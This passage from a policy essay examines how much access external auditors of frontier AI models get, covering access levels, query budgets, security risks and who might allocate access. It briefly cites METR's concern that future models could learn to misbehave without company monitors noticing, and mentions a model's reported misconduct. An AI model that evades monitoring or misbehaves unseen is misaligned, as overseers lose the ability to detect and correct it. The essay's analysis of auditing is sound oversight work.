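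Officials completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made much the same argument about the June order.

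OpenAI's statement is strong evidence that the government can delay a wide release, but the evidence that it now chooses every early user is much weaker. Either way, officials have been deciding who may use a model, and there's no public sign that they have set how many queries anyone may send. METR published its evaluation on the day OpenAI announced the limited preview, so at least one outside evaluator had already used the model. In its account, METR doesn't mention any government role in its access.

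### What the rules require

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, that includes a model's internal components and versions without safeguards. The Code lets "appropriate" mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't define these in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match:

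| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the EU Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: weights, activations and further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

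None of the three access levels is defined by a number of queries. The definitions also need clarifying, because Charnock and colleagues classify METR's kind of access as black-box even when the evaluator can see a model's reasoning, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopt their levels, put access to raw reasoning in AL2.

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, which rates audits by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, the best current practice, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company says. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information and reviews the whole company. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. More queries alone don't raise the level, so an auditor could send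 a billion prompts and still be at AAL-1 if the company had chosen the system and supplied all the other evidence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments that Stan lists concerns how much access the auditors will get.

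Congress could require audits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a pending bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Requiring audits would not by itself give auditors enough access to do them well.

### Deep access and security

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much of what a developer's own staff can see, including the model's internals and how the company trained it. The amount of access would depend on the audit's scope and the level of confidence it was meant to provide. They argue that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under carefully controlled terms.

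Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access makes an auditor less likely to miss a dangerous ability and, with time to repeat tests, less likely to report one that the model doesn't have. Stable access to the same version also lets other people check the result and makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. METR adds that future models might learn to misbehave without the company's monitors noticing, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't check for this because checking would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

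Those who put security first worry that a spy or competitor could use an auditor's access to steal the model, or to learn enough about its design to build a similar one. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, treat this as a reason to control access rather than refuse it. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access could contribute to each threat. These are some of their ratings:

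| What the auditor can use | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

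Hurel and colleagues rate querying and access to evaluation data and results as the two least risky kinds of access overall. They rate querying "high" for only one risk, bypassing safeguards, which auditors are often hired to attempt. A cap on queries would therefore restrict one of the safer kinds of access, and would have no effect on a leak of weights or training data.

One such leak happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone published the full model, including its weights, on BitTorrent. A limit on queries could not have prevented this because the researchers had the model itself.

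The ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They don't measure how often auditors leak information. They also can't serve as units in a budget, because two "medium" ratings can't be added to check whether the total risk is acceptable. Hurel and colleagues come closest to the Census Bureau's reasoning when they warn that long-term access could let an outsider accumulate information, a risk they rate "medium" for querying.

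Their proposed remedies include restricting API access, reviewing query patterns, ending accounts automatically, and letting auditors work with weights only in settings that prevent export. They don't propose a total limit shared by all auditors.

Reviewing queries can catch an auditor who is copying the model, but it also exposes the auditor's hidden test. A secure environment that neither side fully controls could protect both the model and the test. Charnock and colleagues say the tools for this probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

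### Three possible allocators

The developer could most easily start setting auditors' query budgets, because it sees all the traffic to its own model and can enforce a limit. But it would be rationing scrutiny of itself, whereas the Census Bureau's committee rationed information about residents, and most people who used the tables weren't investigating the committee.

A developer that sets the cap on queries could benefit without forbidding any test. Suppose a model fails once in 5,000 trials. An auditor with 3,000 trials has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures. With 30,000 trials, the chance is about one in 400. A developer that suspected the problem could choose the smaller number and say it was protecting trade secrets, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this. The Census Bureau came closest to this position when it added noise to the figures that outsiders needed to judge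 the census itself.

Developers sometimes help auditors more than they have to. OpenAI told METR about its model's misconduct, and METR was reassured that the company had caught it. But access that depends on goodwill can end when an audit goes badly. Under the Accord each company hires its own auditor, so it could replace a demanding auditor with a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing auditors who will favour them. They also suggest disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

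A government body would be less exposed to those commercial pressures. It could also look across several developers, and might notice a distiller who spreads requests among them. The American cases show that officials can persuade a developer to keep people out. But an allocator would need the power to make a developer let an auditor in and to make it give an auditor more time, and the cases don't show that officials have either power.

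Governments also have their own interests. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, whereas Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover harms such as addiction to AI. An American allocator might favour CAISI's priorities and leave very few queries for studying harms like addiction. It might also exclude foreign institutes. Conner says it is unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to AISI.

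CAISI's short history gives reason to doubt its durability. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Officials pushed out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which issued an internal order ending the Census Bureau's use of noise. A body with statutory powers would be harder to override, but Congress would have to agree to create it.

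Third, a consortium of auditors could allocate access. Its members would know which tests overlap and how many trials each one needs, and they could pool their results. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia more narrowly, as a way to combine expertise that no single organisation has. A group called the AI Evaluator Forum already exists, and Charnock and colleagues cite a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations.

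A consortium has power over a developer only if a contract or a law provides it. It couldn't see customers' traffic, so it would have to rely on the developer to report how much the consortium's queries added to the total. Many of its members would depend on developers for income or access. They would also compete for queries, which gives established auditors a reason to leave little for newcomers. Charnock and colleagues also warn of a security risk, that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A consortium could survive a change of government, but any developer that had joined by choice could leave.

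Splitting the job would probably work better. A law could set how much access auditors are entitled to, and the consortium could divide it, since its members know the most about the tests. The developer would still choose the security measures, but would need an outside body's approval to reduce the amount of testing. This is more complicated than the Bureau's single committee, and nobody appears to have tried it.

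### A guaranteed minimum for auditors

The law in that arrangement would guarantee auditors a minimum amount of access, whereas the census budget set a maximum. Suppose each of five auditors were guaranteed 3,000 runs of an AI agent, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. At 300 calls per run, each auditor would need 900,000 calls. The five together would need 4.5 million, about a day and a half of Alibaba's reported peak traffic. Those calls would add very little to the risk that a model already on sale is copied.

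The developer of a widely used model should be able to give every auditor a guaranteed minimum share of queries without capping anyone else, because auditors need so few compared with its customers. Under a privacy budget, the minimum shares can add up to more than the total available.

Unreleased models are a harder case because auditors may account for much of their outside use. For these models, the guarantee should probably come with restrictions on where auditors work and what they can take away, rather than a cut in queries.

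The guarantee would have to specify the model version, the speed, the length of access and whether the auditor can see the model's reasoning, as well as the number of runs. Otherwise, a developer could supply the promised runs on a version with extra safeguards, or too slowly for the auditor to finish before the release. Auditors would also need a way to ask for more when they found something suspicious, or the developer could treat the guaranteed minimum as a maximum.

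### Time, computing power and staff

Queries may not be the scarcest resource. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, three million single prompts would be 0.3% of daily traffic, so computing power should rarely limit that kind of audit. Three million agent runs of 300 calls each would be 90% of daily traffic, and somebody would have to pay for them. At a hypothetical one cent per call, those 900 million calls would cost $9 million.

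The deadline would also be a problem. To finish in a week, the auditor would have to make about 89,000 calls a minute, day and night. Over four weeks, slightly longer than the 20 working days some evaluators get, the rate would still be about 22,000 calls a minute.

People's time may run out before computing power does. If an expert took ten minutes to read each transcript, 3,000 runs would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. AI can do some of the reading, but METR's result shows that a lot can depend on a judgement about which runs count. The developer's staff also have to set up secure access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people with the experience or time to do this, and suggest standard procedures and a dedicated liaison at the company.

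The supply of auditors is limited too. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in auditing capacity among the conditions for their plan, and six large companies have just agreed to hire auditors by the same date. In the short run, an allocator might help more by sharing out experienced auditors' time than queries.
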